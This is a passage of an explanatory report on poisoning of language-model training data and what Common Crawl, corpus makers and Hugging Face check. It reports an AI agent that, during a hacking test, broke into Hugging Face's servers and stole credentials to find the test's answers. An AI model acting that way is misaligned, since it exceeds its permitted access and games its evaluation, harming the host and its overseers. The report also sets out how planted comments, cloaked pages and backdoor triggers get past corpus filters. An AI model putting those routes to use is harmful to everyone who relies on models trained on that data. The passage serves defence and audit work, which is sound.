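That December, Constellation Network announced the "launch" of a blockchain for the archive. It invited developers to start using "verified historical crawls", but said the checks would come to Common Crawl's standard releases only in the following months. In April 2025, Common Crawl (2025) still described the work as a goal. It planned to publish hashes of its data on the blockchain so that anyone could verify a copy from any source, and expected to do so later that year.

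Nothing public shows that this happened. Common Crawl lists eight kinds of file for the November 2026 release, and none of them contains checksums for the others. The release announcement does not mention a blockchain, and no post on Common Crawl's blog from August 2025 to November 2026 reports delivery. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, 2026) gives the organisation's priorities as language coverage, openness and support for research.

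Constellation said in 2024 that it had recorded hashes for some older crawls, and it may well have done so. Those hashes would not cover the recent releases, however, and no corpus maker or developer has publicly reported checking a download against the blockchain. The only prospective user Constellation named was TraceAI, a research project that was still testing its own system.

Common Crawl could do this without a blockchain. It could sign a list of its files' SHA-256 hashes, post the list on its website and give copies to a few universities and libraries. An attacker would then have to alter every copy without anyone noticing. The hashes of 100,000 files take up 3.2 megabytes, about as much as one photograph. Constellation had its own reason to prefer a blockchain, since the scheme was to use its cryptocurrency.

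### What hashing would cost

Computing the hashes would cost almost nothing. Suppose that one processor core can hash 500 megabytes per second. For the whole November release, uncompressed:

382 TiB ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

4.2 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (5 × 10⁸ bytes per second) ≈ 840,000 seconds ≈ 233 core-hours.

A machine with 64 cores would finish hashing the uncompressed data in under four hours. At an assumed five cents per core-hour, this would cost about $12. In practice it would cost less, because Common Crawl would hash the compressed files that people download, which takes about 54 core-hours. Hashing the entire 10-petabyte archive would take roughly 6,000 core-hours, or $300.

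Staff time would cost more. A month of the chief technology officer's time, at his 2024 salary, comes to about $14,000, or 1% of the organisation's spending that year. Most of the work would not need repeating for each release.

So cost does not explain the delay. A more likely reason is that few users have asked for the hashes, since there is no public report of anyone tampering with a release. The case for them became a little stronger in April 2026, when Common Crawl began placing copies on Hugging Face as an experiment, because each new storage location gives someone another place to alter the files.

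But hashes would only protect against changes made after a page is captured, which require an attacker to break into Amazon's storage or a mirror. An attacker can more easily plant text before capture, as in the pear-tree example, because that only requires writing a comment or owning a website.

### Why a bad page is hard to recall

If a researcher discovered 250 poisoned pages in the November release, Common Crawl would need to withdraw them and notify everyone who had downloaded them. It has never had to do this because of poisoning, but publishers have spent years asking it to remove their articles.

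The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its material in July 2023, and that November a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers and other rights holders, made a similar request in July 2024. Five months later, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that it had removed about 50% of the material. Other publishers received messages putting the figure at 50%, then 70%, then 80%.

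In November 2025 Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that many of the articles were still in the archives, in files that showed no sign of modification since 2016. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *The Nonprofit Doing the AI Industry’s Dirty Work*, that the foundation "appears to be lying to publishers" and masking what its archives contain. Common Crawl's search tool could return "no captures" for a publisher's site while the site's articles remained in the files.

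Skrenta replied the same day that the accusation was false. He wrote that WARC files are immutable and that Common Crawl cannot edit them after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes the old captures inaccessible through its public tools and indices. He added that the search tool was never meant to confirm a removal, and that nobody had claimed the work was instantaneous or complete.

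The reply describes what Common Crawl does but doesn't explain the percentages. If nobody can delete anything from the files, it is hard to see what the lawyer meant by half. According to PPC Land, Skrenta did not answer when Reisner asked where the figures came from. The News/Media Alliance sent Common Crawl a letter of demands in April 2026, and another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter in June. Tobitt reported that Digital Content Next complained that Common Crawl had sometimes confirmed it was complying, then later blamed the cost of technical problems for not doing so.

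Archivists follow a rule of immutability, but nothing physically enforces it. Free software can copy records into new files, as Boxman was doing when he ran into trouble. Common Crawl also reserves the right in its terms to remove any content at any time, as the News/Media Alliance pointed out. But removing a record is laborious because it shifts everything after it. Common Crawl would have to correct the index as well, and any hash it had published for the file would no longer match.

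The amount of work depends on how many files contain the pages to be removed. The 250 poisoned pages could be in at most 250 of the release's 100,000 files. Each file is about a gigabyte, so Common Crawl would have to rewrite at most about 240 gigabytes, or a quarter of 1% of the release. A large newspaper's articles could be spread over many files in every release for more than a decade. So despite its trouble with the publishers, Common Crawl might still be able to recall a small poisoning attack if someone could tell it exactly which pages to remove.

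Common Crawl's current practice of hiding index entries would make matters worse if applied to a poisoned page. A corpus maker who processes the files in bulk doesn't need the index and would still get the page, but an investigator who looked up its address to see whether it was in the archive might find nothing.

Even a real deletion would not remove the copies that others already hold. According to PPC Land, developers have made more than 50 training datasets from Common Crawl. Google built C4 from a single release in 2019, and changing that release today would not change C4. LAION had the same problem when it withdrew its index. Permanent hashes on a blockchain would add a small complication, because the poisoned file would still match its hash after Common Crawl had replaced it. A recall therefore needs a public notice that corpus makers can apply to data they already hold.

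### Whose job it is

Stefan Baack, who wrote the Mozilla Foundation's study, suggested that Common Crawl require its users to credit it, to make the data easier to trace. Skrenta told The Atlantic that he had read the suggestion and would not adopt it. "We can't police that whole thing," he said. "It's not our job."

He was talking about attribution, and he has not publicly said the same about poisoning. But Common Crawl took a similar position when the British government consulted on copyright and AI. It argued that whoever trains on the data should have to apply publishers' opt-outs, and not the organisations that crawl sites to create archives.

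There is a good argument for not vetting the pages. People use the archive for much besides training models, and some of them, such as researchers who study spam or propaganda, need the pages that vetting would remove. Common Crawl also cannot know what each user would consider harmful.

The library comparison is weaker for the AI companies that now help pay for the archive. Common Crawl's staff have co-written papers on training data and shown developers how to use the archive for training, according to PPC Land. The staff know who these users are and what they need. Common Crawl could also flag a page without deleting it, as a library can add a note to its catalogue without removing the book.

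### Counting one propaganda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian news in many languages. Some researchers suspect its operators are writing more for AI models than for human readers. For *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion documents from Common Crawl's 2013 to 2024 releases for 306 domains associated with the network. He counted 3,783 documents from these domains in 2013, 879,992 in 2020 and 1,966,501 in 2024. He also found about 29,000 in Nemotron, a corpus Nvidia had already filtered.

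These numbers are probably much too high as a count of propaganda. Brandizzi estimated that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda. If that share held for 2024, about 53,000 of that year's documents would be hardcore propaganda. Ukrainian and Slovak made up 68% of the documents, and both countries have well-known legitimate newspapers with Pravda ("truth") in their names. If the list included their websites, that would explain much of the total, including the large numbers from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. But the count also misses English documents, which Brandizzi lacked the computing power to include.

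There is no reliable count, but the exercise is still useful because it shows how much computing such a search takes. Brandizzi needed 1,482 processor-hours, equivalent to about 112 for a release the size of November's. Common Crawl could check every new release against a list of suspect domains with less computing than it would take to hash the release's uncompressed text. It would be harder to compile a list that reliably separates propaganda sites from newspapers.

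### Warnings, lists and timing

Common Crawl already has a way to attach such warnings. In 2025 it added annotations from GneissWeb, an IBM project, to its index. The annotations rate the quality of pages and label their subjects, such as medicine or education, so that users can choose which pages to take. IBM made the judgements and Common Crawl distributed them. A group that tracks propaganda or hacked websites could supply warnings in the same way, under its own name. The pages would stay in the archive for people who study them, and each corpus maker could decide whose warnings to trust.

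Such warnings would mainly catch sources that somebody already suspects, and would miss a poisoned comment on a respectable forum. But Common Crawl's staff can look for hostile text themselves, and have done so at least once. For *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, they examined 584,107 files that websites had written for AI models to read. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model that reads them. These files are a tiny and unusually suspicious part of the crawl, but the staff could also scan samples of ordinary pages.

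A public list of suspect captures would also help people who had already downloaded the data, if they had kept the address or record number of each page. Common Crawl publishes something similar for copyright. Its opt-out registry, which it began in 2025 after publishers sent legal requests, lists sites that have opted out, with a single entry covering more than 900 news sites. Publishers complain that the registry doesn't tell users what to do about these sites, and the News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* includes a demand for a warning against unauthorised use. A list of suspect pages would also need clear instructions, and a way for site owners to appeal, because a false entry could lead to an honest site being excluded from many corpora. Publishing the list would also reveal to attackers which of their pages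 had been found.

Less predictable timing would help Common Crawl less than it would help Wikipedia. An attacker can see which sites Common Crawl is likely to visit often, because it gives priority to sites that are few links away from the rest of the web and publishes the rankings. But the November crawl took two weeks, and an attacker posting a comment would find it hard to guess the hour when the crawler would reach that page. The comment would have to stay up until then, so prompt moderation already gives some protection.

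Random timing does not protect against a hostile site owner, because CCBot announces its name to every server. The owner can show poisoned text to the crawler and an ordinary page to everyone else. Common Crawl could expose this by fetching some pages again under another name, but it has told publishers that its crawler always identifies itself, and it is in no position to break that promise now. An outside group could make the second visit instead and compare the results. Checking 1% of the November release would mean fetching 22 million pages. If the group waited a week before the second visit, it would also find comments that moderators had since deleted. Most differences would be harmless, because web pages change often, but corpus makers would have good reason to leave out text that a site's own moderators had removed.

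## Makers of filtered text corpora: what their filters let through

A poisoned page in Common Crawl's archive still has to pass a corpus maker's filters before a model trains on it. Three corpora matter most because many other groups build on them. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, makes Dolma for its own Olmo models and publishes it. A large group of university and company researchers built DCLM as a common testbed for comparing filters. Hugging Face makes FineWeb. Nearly all the documents in these corpora come from Common Crawl, but the Allen Institute reweights its sources before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the paper that describes Dolma 3, reports that 76% of the tokens in the final mix come from Common Crawl.

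Corpus makers also borrow from each other. The Allen Institute used DCLM's extracted text and did its own extraction only for the releases that DCLM had not covered. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish language model whose makers started from the Turkish part of FineWeb2, then ran similar filters over newer Common Crawl releases. A better filter in one maker's pipeline could therefore protect many models, but only once somebody rebuilds the corpus with it.

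### From 252.6 billion documents to 9.7 billion

The Allen Institute started Dolma 3 with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases. A program called an extractor pulled the readable text out of each page's code and dropped menus and other clutter. Simple rules then removed spam sites, documents that were too short or too full of symbols, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut this to 9.7 billion. A small classifier then scored each document by how closely it resembled examples of good explanations and chatbot answers, and the Institute drew more heavily on documents with high scores.

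None of these steps tests for an attack, but a process that discards 96% of its input might remove most poison by accident.

### Following a planted comment

In July 2026 Graf and colleagues published HalfLife, a way to measure this. They scanned 181,857 pages from 200 files of Common Crawl's December 2025 release for the code of comment systems, and replaced any comments they found with their own text, a question and answer averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the altered pages through Dolma 3's extractor and filters. They posted nothing on real websites, because that could have harmed the sites or their users, but they did post comments on a private WordPress site to confirm that a crawler would pick them up.

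Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The attacker doesn't directly control whether site owners accept comments, what the crawler's operator stores, or which extractor and filters the corpus maker chooses. The 5.5% pass rate for filtering combines three tests: 28.8% of pages passed the general rules, 40.4% of those passed the English filter, and 47.1% of the pages still left scored high enough on quality. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2% passed, so the filters removed most pages for reasons that had little to do with the poison.

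Attackers could not use advertisements to get text into Common Crawl. The researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because browsers load advertisements by running scripts and Common Crawl stores pages without running them. When they opened 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, most advertisements were in separate frames, and none of the text in the pages' own code came from an advertiser.

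### How to read the 0.13%

Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13%, a share of crawled pages before filtering, with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, which have already been filtered. The two figures therefore aren't directly comparable. Multiplying the first two probabilities shows that about 2.4% of crawled pages would carry a planted comment after extraction. If those pages then pass the filters about as often as other pages, which the Dolma 3 figures roughly support, they would make up around 2% of the finished corpus, some thirty times Wikipedia's share.

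This is a ceiling, since it assumes that the attacker comments on every page that has comments, or about 75 million pages in a release the size of November's. A real attacker would need far fewer. The researchers estimate that getting 250 poisoned documents into the corpus would take attempts on 100,000 to a million pages. That range allows for some bad luck, but it also counts pages that turn out to have no comments. An attacker can see which pages have them, and would then need about

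250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 successful comments.

Posting these comments may be harder than this suggests. In another count, the researchers found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account. If only those pages are open to attack, the 0.13% falls to 0.03%, though an attacker can register accounts. That count came from 100 archive files and implies that roughly one page in six has comments, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.4%. The researchers also did not measure how many comments spam filters and moderators would delete before the crawler arrived. The figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents each contained hundreds of random tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would plant a backdoor.

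### Full stops and nonsense

Graf and colleagues tested only one pipeline, and using a different extractor could change the result. Dolma 3 and DCLM use Resiliparse, while FineWeb uses Trafilatura. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extractors, Resiliparse let through 22.8% of the clutter it should have dropped, and Trafilatura let through 6.6%. So fewer planted comments might reach FineWeb, although comments are harder than menus to tell apart from article text.

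For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 outputs from Poison Fountain, the service that supplies website owners with poisoned data. They checked a sample of 322 by hand and found invented facts, broken logic or similar errors in 68% of it. They also ran the prose outputs through their own reconstructions of three filtering pipelines. The DCLM version kept 0.1% of the prose, the FineWeb version kept 13.0%, and the version for C4, Google's older corpus, kept 50.8%.

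DCLM's filters were so strict that they rejected almost 99% of a sample of documents already in FineWeb, so its low figure doesn't show that they recognised the poison. Most of the Poison Fountain text resembled software documentation. A single rule, that most words must contain a letter, accounted for 97% of the removals, and it rejected genuine documentation even more often.

The team also copied the page layout of a homemade crawler trap, a site that feeds crawlers endless generated pages, and filled it with nonsense. FineWeb's filters kept 91.9% of the pages. When paragraphs didn't end in full stops, the filters kept 16.4%.

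Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl's releases for January to June 2026. They also searched 443 million documents in FineWeb and found one page from Nepenthes, another crawler trap. This page of nonsense had passed all of FineWeb's filters, including a language test that rated it English with 98.5% confidence, though a single page will do no harm.

### What the comments do to a model

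The brand-preference experiment by Graf and colleagues suggests how much planted comments matter. After training on clean data, their largest model (1.3 billion parameters) chose the brand promoted by the planted comments in 52.5% of comparisons it had not seen before. With 0.1% of its training tokens poisoned, it chose that brand 71.5% of the time, a rise of 19.0 points. After instruction tuning, the difference from a clean model was only 2.6 points.

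With a hundredth as much poison, 0.001% of tokens, the model still shifted by 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 after. The poison in these tests carried "User" and "Assistant" labels, which a filter could easily spot. Without the labels, a 0.1% dose worked about as well before tuning, but its effect on the largest model disappeared afterward.

The model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the smaller dose of 0.001% is about 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about 10,000 comments in the finished corpus, and an attacker would have to post around 260,000 for that many to end up in it. This seems like too much work for a shift of two points in a small tuned model. A backdoor might be more useful to an attacker, but the researchers did not train models on one.

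### Treating comments differently

Graf and colleagues suggest that extractors drop comments, or that corpus makers put them through stricter filters than the rest of the page. Suppose this cut the share of comments surviving extraction from 71.9% to 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then

0.034 × 0.10 × 0.055 ≈ 0.00019, or 0.019%.

Inclusion would fall about sevenfold, and the attacker would need around 45,000 successful comments instead of 6,300.

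Most of the software needed to remove comment sections already exists. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* lists one option that sets whether comment sections count as main content and another that skips chosen parts of a page. Trafilatura can also leave comments out. It is unclear how many comments these settings would miss on real pages, because websites label their comment sections in many ways.

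Comments have to be separated from the article during extraction, because afterwards the page is plain text with nothing to mark where one ends and the other begins. A group that starts from DCLM's extracted text would have to go back to the raw pages. One of the faster extractors in *WCXB* takes 44 milliseconds a page. At that speed, reprocessing Dolma 3's 252.6 billion documents would take about 3 million core-hours, or around $150,000 at five cents per core-hour. A corpus maker who is already extracting the pages would pay almost nothing extra.

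The more serious problem with deleting all comments is the loss of corrections, answers and ordinary conversation. On the pear-tree forum, the best pruning advice may be in the replies. Some corpus makers are trying to keep more of this material. *AICC* (2025) presents a new extractor that scored 0.77 on forums and question-and-answer pages, compared with 0.53 for Resiliparse, where 1 is a perfect match with the correct text. Asking corpus makers to filter comments more strictly is therefore more realistic than asking them to delete all comments.

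Another proposal is provenance-aware filtering, which would flag or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. By the researchers' figures, these are only about 0.8% of crawled pages. The filtering would mainly affect small blogs and hobby sites, and it would penalize good articles for having open comment boxes beneath them. Lowering a page's weight would also achieve less than removing it, because an attacker could make up for a halved chance of selection by posting twice as many comments.

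Corpus makers could also compare captures of the same page over time and treat newly added comments as riskier. They would lose some of the newest text, such as reactions to recent news and the latest answers on active forums. The comparison would not work for pages with no earlier capture, and about a third of the addresses in Common Crawl's November release were new to its crawler.

For other pages, the Allen Institute already keeps only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-identical ones. This removes a planted comment if moderators have deleted it by the next capture, but it also replaces an old clean copy with a newly poisoned one. The Institute could compare the copies before discarding any. An attacker could still succeed by planting comments on neglected sites, where they can stay up for years.

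Some corpus makers already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose because this can improve training, and the practice may also help against poisoning. When Graf and colleagues tried it on poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, the trigger for a jailbreak in 6.7%, and claims that one brand was better in 65.3%. Rewriting thus disrupts backdoors that depend on odd strings but leaves in most false claims written in fluent prose.

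### Why the filters have not changed

There is no public sign that the Allen Institute, DCLM's makers or Hugging Face have adopted any of the three proposals since July. The Allen Institute almost certainly knows about them, because Noah Smith, a co-author of the paper, works there. But five months is a short time to design and release a new corpus.

But corpus makers have more incentive to raise benchmark scores than to prevent poisoning. They choose their methods by training small models and comparing their scores. The Allen Institute trained many models of 30 million parameters to decide how to mix its sources, and guided its decisions with 43 tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. None of the tests measures resistance to poisoning. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that DCLM chose Resiliparse over Trafilatura to extract text because models did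 equally well on text from both, but Resiliparse ran eight times as fast.

Corpus makers are also under pressure to keep more text. *FLUX* (2026) describes the main difficulty in designing filters as a trade-off between quality and the number of tokens kept. In *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), Li, Gardner and colleagues ran the same pages through three extractors and then DCLM's filters. Only 39% of the pages that passed did so with more than one extractor. Combining the results yielded up to 71% more tokens with no loss on standard benchmarks, but it also gives each poisoned page three chances to pass the filters.

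A filter aimed at attacks would also be hard to build. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned mathematics problems among 5,040 clean ones, then searched for them with three programs that detect unusual text and a language model that judged quality. Most configurations found none of the poisoned problems, and the best missed most of them. Web text differs from mathematics problems, but a well-written planted comment would also look normal.

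False alarms should bother corpus makers less than they bother users of image datasets. A maker who already discards 96% of documents loses little by discarding another 0.1%. But it is hard to show that this extra filtering achieves anything, because nobody knows how much poison the data contained. HalfLife's code is public, so a corpus maker could instead use it to report how many simulated comments get through its filters. Users could then compare corpora on that number, and makers could use it to show that their filters had improved.

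### Open recipes

Publishing a filter lets attackers test pages against it. Hugging Face's free data-processing library, datatrove, includes a script that reproduces all of FineWeb. Anyone planning to poison the corpus can use the script to check beforehand whether a page would pass the filters.

Graf and colleagues tried something similar with Dolma 3's filters. They had GPT-4.1 write comments, checked which ones survived, and gave it the results for further rounds. The survival rate did not rise significantly, probably because the filters score the whole page and a short comment changes little of it. The experiment with full stops suggests that site owners, who control the whole page, have more to gain from knowing the rules than commenters do.

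Auditors need the same openness. Zhang and colleagues could find the Nepenthes page because FineWeb is free to download, and Graf and colleagues could measure survival because the Allen Institute had released its filters. Outsiders can't do either for a private corpus. Publishing the corpus but not the filters would not help much, because attackers could search the corpus for their own text and learn which of it got through. A corpus maker could instead keep one detection rule private until the corpus is finished, then publish both together. Attackers would learn the rule too late to evade it in that release, but they could plan around it for the next.

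## Hugging Face: what a dataset host checks and what it does not

FineWeb, DCLM and Dolma are all available on Hugging Face, so the company could in principle take steps to protect all three at once. It made FineWeb, but it only stores and distributes nearly everything else on the platform.

### Versions, accounts and half a million datasets

Anyone with an account on Hugging Face can create a repository, a folder of files with a web page describing them. Hugging Face decides what people may upload, which scans run on the files and what visitors see on the page. It also writes a free, widely used Python library, called datasets, that downloads and opens a dataset with one line of code, so it controls the library's default settings too.

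Hugging Face repositories are built on Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The site keeps a history of each repository's versions and lets anyone compare two of them. Git computes each version's ID from a hash of its contents. A user who gives the library that ID, which programmers call pinning, will keep getting the same files even if the publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, later uploads different ones. Publishers on Hugging Face get these hashes automatically, whereas LAION had to download billions of pictures to provide hashes to its users.

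By default, however, the library fetches the newest version, so a malicious update reaches everyone who hasn't pinned. Pinning also protects users only if nobody has tampered with Hugging Face's own servers. Publishers can guard against such tampering by signing their versions with GPG, a standard encryption program, but they don't have to. Neither pinning nor signing works well with the company's newer Storage Buckets, where an owner can overwrite a file without keeping the earlier version.

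*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) counted 570,802 datasets on Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found only 24,065 in March 2023, and 82 of those accounted for 80% of all downloads. Model downloads are still about as concentrated. Hugging Face (2026) reported that the top 200 of more than two million models made up 49.6% of downloads.

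If the 2023 proportion still holds for datasets, about 2,000 account for 80% of downloads. Many of the others have little to do with language models. Robotics was the largest category in 2025, with 26,991 datasets, while text generation had only about 5,000. To look closely at the data most likely to end up in chatbots, a host would need to examine only a few thousand of its roughly half a million datasets.

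Download counts are an imperfect measure of a dataset's influence, though. A developer may download a corpus once and train a model that millions of people use, while an automated test may download a tiny dataset every night.

### Scanning for malware

According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Malware Scanning*, the company scans every file in a repository each time someone uploads a new version. Each file gets a badge marking it as fine or infected, and the repository's page shows a warning if any file fails the scan.

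Another scan checks files saved in pickle, a Python format for storing objects. Opening a pickle file can run any code its author put in it, which is dangerous because many people share models this way. Hugging Face's scanner lists the software the file would call, so users can see whether a file presented as model weights would also run system commands.

Security companies have since added their own tools. In August 2025 Cisco began scanning every public file uploaded to the platform with an updated version of ClamAV, a free antivirus program, according to GIXtools' *Cisco teams with Hugging Face for AI model anti-malware*. In October VirusTotal (2025), which combines scan results from many antivirus programs, announced that its results would appear next to files on Hugging Face. The partnership covers more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories, according to Plushcap's *Hugging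 Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*.

This is more than other hosts do. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls Hugging Face the only major hub that integrates scanners. The company has an interest in scanning because a platform known for spreading viruses would soon lose its users.

### When datasets could run code

For years, a dataset on Hugging Face could include a loading script, a small Python program that converted files in unusual formats into something Hugging Face's library could read. When a user asked for the dataset, the library downloaded the script and ran it on the user's computer by default.

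In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) searched for malicious loading scripts in Hugging Face datasets. They worked with Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that kept its own mirror of the platform. Their program traced what each script did with the information it read, such as whether it collected details of the computer and sent them to an outside address. Of 176,386 datasets, 6,578 had loading scripts, and nine of those scripts were malicious. One stole saved passwords and cookies from Chrome. Another sent its author the user's name and a list of the programs running on the machine.

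Nine is a tiny number, and the team noted that some of the suspicious code it found in models and datasets was written by other researchers as a harmless demonstration. But none of the five scanners it reviewed, including Hugging Face's pickle scanner, checked loading scripts.

At the time, Hugging Face planned to make users opt in before a script could run. In July 2025, version 4.0.0 of the library dropped support for loading scripts altogether.

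This annoyed users. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a thread on the company's forum, a user reported an error when opening a well-known language dataset. The suggested fix was to load a converted copy from a different account. In another thread, *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, the advice was to install a version of the library older than 4.0.0, which makes the old datasets work again but also brings back the danger that Hugging Face had removed.

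Even so, the change shows how much power the host has. Hugging Face removed a risky feature for everyone who installs the current library, even though this meant some datasets would stop loading. The developers of img2dataset, by contrast, left their hash check optional.

### Poisoned text passes the scans

A malicious script harms whoever runs it, but poisoned text contains nothing to run and instead harms people who later use a model trained on it. An antivirus program would therefore pass a corpus with 250 planted documents as readily as a clean one.

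Hugging Face's partners know about the threat. VirusTotal mentioned data poisoning and hidden backdoors when it announced the partnership, and Cisco listed poisoned datasets among the risks to AI. But the tools VirusTotal described look for dangerous code and unsafe file formats. There is no public sign that Hugging Face or either partner checks the text of datasets for poison. A user who sees a clean badge on a dataset could easily assume that someone has.

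Such an examination may not work. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) poisoned a standard set of instructions and answers to change a model's attitude towards a chosen target, and found that the poison could survive word-frequency filters, language models acting as judges, and paraphrasing. Most of the detectors in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* also found nothing. Hugging Face already uses language models to sort through its security alerts and could use them on datasets, but on this evidence they would miss careful attacks.

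A simple program might still catch careless poisoning by flagging datasets in which the same odd string keeps appearing before gibberish, as it does in the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. Hugging Face could run it on the few thousand most important text datasets. A clean result would only mean that the dataset had passed a test for crude attacks, and the badge would have to make that clear.

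The host also can't simply delete every poisoned dataset it finds, because researchers publish some on purpose. *Phantom Transfer* released four, labelled as poisoned, so that others could test defences on them, and argued that making people request access would achieve little because the attack is easy to reproduce. Requiring such labels would be more sensible than a ban, though anyone could still copy the files into a new repository and leave the label off.

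### The breach of July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's systems. The company processes uploaded datasets on its own servers, for instance to compute statistics. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the dataset exploited two flaws in this processing to run code on one of the servers. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for cloud services, and moved into several internal groups of servers over a weekend.

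The intruder was an AI agent acting without a human operator. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an agent driving a cyberattack. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), traced the agent to an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. Hugging Face believes the agent guessed that the platform might host the test's solutions and broke in to steal them. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions over four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July.

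One flaw involved HDF5, a common format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to data in other files, and the agent used this to read files on the server, including some that contained passwords. The other flaw let text in a dataset's configuration run as code. Chizhik (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Hacked* that both flaws came from convenience features. Loading scripts were also a convenience feature. Hugging Face had stopped its current library from running strangers' scripts a year earlier, but a stranger's dataset could still run code on the company's servers.

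The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seemed related to the test. It also read some search query records. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean.

The agent may well have been able to alter a hosted dataset. It held stolen cloud credentials, and Forkast reported that it had also obtained write access to source code. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding no unauthorised change doesn't prove that nobody had the access to make one. The agent was looking for answers to a test and had no apparent reason to poison anyone's data, but the platform would have been a very good place to start for an intruder who wanted to.

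Anyone who downloaded a dataset before 9 July and kept its hashes can download the same version again and compare the hashes. Signatures would help everyone else. Their main advantage over the hashes Hugging Face already provides is that an intruder who controls the server can replace a published hash but can't forge a signature without the publisher's private key.

### Did harm to the host make it faster?

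Hugging Face had closed both flaws by 16 July, three days after the agent's last recorded action. It also rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials, tightened the rules on what may run on its servers, and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an engineer within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face had followed the same pattern earlier. In *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*, another thread on its forum, the company explained that it had turned off the dataset viewer, which shows a preview on the website, for datasets with loading scripts because people had been abusing it. The company then looked for a lasting solution. It was slower to protect users' own computers, removing loading scripts from the library most of a year after *Models Are Codes* was published.

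This is weak evidence that companies act fastest when they are the ones being harmed. Removing loading scripts broke datasets that people were using, so it was reasonable to take longer over that than over fixing a flaw in a private server, which inconveniences almost nobody.

The repairs protect Hugging Face from the next malicious dataset, and its users from an intruder who gets in the same way. None of them would find planted text in a corpus or alert people who had already downloaded it. The breach gave the company a strong reason to treat datasets as a source of attacks on its servers, but no new reason to worry about how they affect the models trained on them.

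### Warning people who already have the data

Suppose a popular corpus contained 250 poisoned documents for six weeks before the publisher noticed and uploaded a clean version. New users would get the clean version. People who downloaded the corpus during those six weeks would still have the poisoned documents, and those who pinned the poisoned version would keep getting it, since pinning is meant to stop the data from changing. Disabling the dataset, as Hugging Face did with a copy of LAION-5B, would not help people who had already downloaded it.

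The company's malware procedure has the same gap. Its documentation advises the owner of an infected repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". That label is fair to new visitors, but someone who had already downloaded the file would find no warning on the page, and the documentation doesn't mention notifying past downloaders. This matters because antivirus programs often can't detect a malicious file until people have been downloading it for some time.

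Hugging Face has much of what it would need to send warnings. It has a notification system, and it can identify people who download a dataset while logged in. For gated datasets, which require users to request access, it has a record of everyone granted access. But anyone can download an ordinary public dataset without an account, and some companies copy the platform wholesale. Ant Group's mirror held 179.4 terabytes of models and datasets, and Hugging Face could not have known which employees used which ones.

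After the breach, Hugging Face said it would contact affected parties directly and advised everyone else to replace their access tokens, the passwords that programs use. In a comment under the disclosure, a reader asked whether there was a feed for future security notices, but no answer appears on the page.

The library offers a better way to reach people than e-mail. Each time it opens a dataset, it could compare the version's ID with a public list of recalled versions and print a warning if it finds a match. At 20 bytes per ID, a list of 10,000 recalled versions would be 200 kilobytes. The warning would reach users without accounts, including those opening a copy they saved months earlier, as long as the library could get the latest list.

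It would reach a corpus maker who had already mixed the poisoned data into a new corpus only if that maker had kept the IDs of every dataset used and checked them again. It would not fix a model already trained on the data, though the developer would at least know to test the model.

### What the company could change by itself

Hugging Face could add recall notices to its library without asking any other organisation. Deciding which datasets to recall is harder, since the publisher of a wrongly recalled dataset might sue. Leaving a dataset off the list also carries legal risk, because a company that runs a recall list may seem to vouch for every dataset that isn't on it.

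Hugging Face could avoid most disputes by letting publishers recall their own versions. But hostile publishers would not recall data they had poisoned, and honest ones may prefer to replace a bad version quietly. Outside researchers could issue warnings under their own names, as they could for Common Crawl. Hugging Face would still have to deal with spam and malicious accusations, but it would not have to judge whether a dataset was poisoned.

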